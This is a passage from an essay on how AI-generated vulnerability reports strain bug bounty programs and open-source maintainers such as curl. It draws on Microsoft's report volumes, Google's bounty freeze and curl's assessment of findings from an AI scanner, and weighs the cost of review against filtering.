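Microsoft's figures show the same effect on a larger scale. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, heard a Microsoft employee present them at a conference in October and reports them in *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026). Submissions had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw did not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. At an hour each, disproving these reports takes 2,400 hours a month, or about 15 full-time engineers. At the old volume of 1,000 submissions a month, it would have taken only 420 hours even at the peak rate.

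From October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bug bounty. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google promised an update in early 2027 and directed researchers to its other programs in the meantime.

Google's complaint seems to contradict Stenberg, who wrote in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared. Money may explain part of the difference, because Google was still paying for flaws, whereas curl's junk reports largely stopped soon after it ended payments. But AI models were also improving during those months, and curl's record doesn't show how much each change contributed. Verification programs offer a valuable reward for a successful application, so in this respect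 they resemble Google's program more than curl's after payments ended.

Other programs limit AI-assisted submissions, restrict researchers with low reputations or accept only one report at a time from each person. Ellis accepts these rules as a way to buy time but calls them a Band-Aid, because a flaw is a risk no matter who finds it. Ellis would rather give researchers better tools and training. This objection is strong for bug reports, since a program that turns away a newcomer may never hear of a real problem. It is weaker for access to a dangerous model, where turning someone away can also prevent harm.

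### Whether AI can do the reviewing

The published figures don't show that AI has restored reviewing capacity. The imbalance exists because finding possible vulnerabilities costs much less than checking them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, quotes an estimate from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells security software, and a reviewer might dismiss many of the findings in less than 30 minutes, but reviewing would still cost far more than scanning.

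AI has made part of the review easier. Reports now often include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem, which reporters once found hard to write. A reproducer proves that the software misbehaves, but the reviewer still has to decide whether an attacker could use the misbehaviour. Stenberg thinks AI models, like human reporters, judge this badly.

By November 18, the curl team had assessed all 45 flaws reported by Anthropic's OSS Scanner. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it described. The scanner found a real problem in 41 cases, but it labelled all 45 as vulnerabilities, nine times as many as curl did, partly because curl has raised its threshold for what counts as one. Many reports included a suggested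 patch, but for most repairs a person still had to work through the long text and write the fix.

Software could instead dismiss bad reports before a person reads them. Suppose Microsoft had a filter that caught 90% of the false reports and wrongly discarded only 1% of the rest. It would save 2,160 hours a month but discard 76 reports of real problems. Ellis helped design Bugcrowd's review queue on the principle that it should never discard a real flaw. He still supports this principle because a false alarm takes up an hour, while a missed flaw stays open and may drive its finder away. Letting software settle only the clear cases, as eVetting does for security clearances, would save little time here, since plausible reports that turn out to be false take up much of the reviewers' time.

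More people helping gave curl some relief in November. Publishing the less severe reports let outsiders help assess and fix them, though it also gave attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before its fix shipped. By November 21, more than 200 people had contributed code that year, a record, and many of the newcomers used AI tools. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that day that he now spent more of his time reviewing other people's changes. According to his email of December 5, 2026, curl had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication when OSS Scanner sent another 25 findings, all of low severity. The team postponed the new findings until after its next release.
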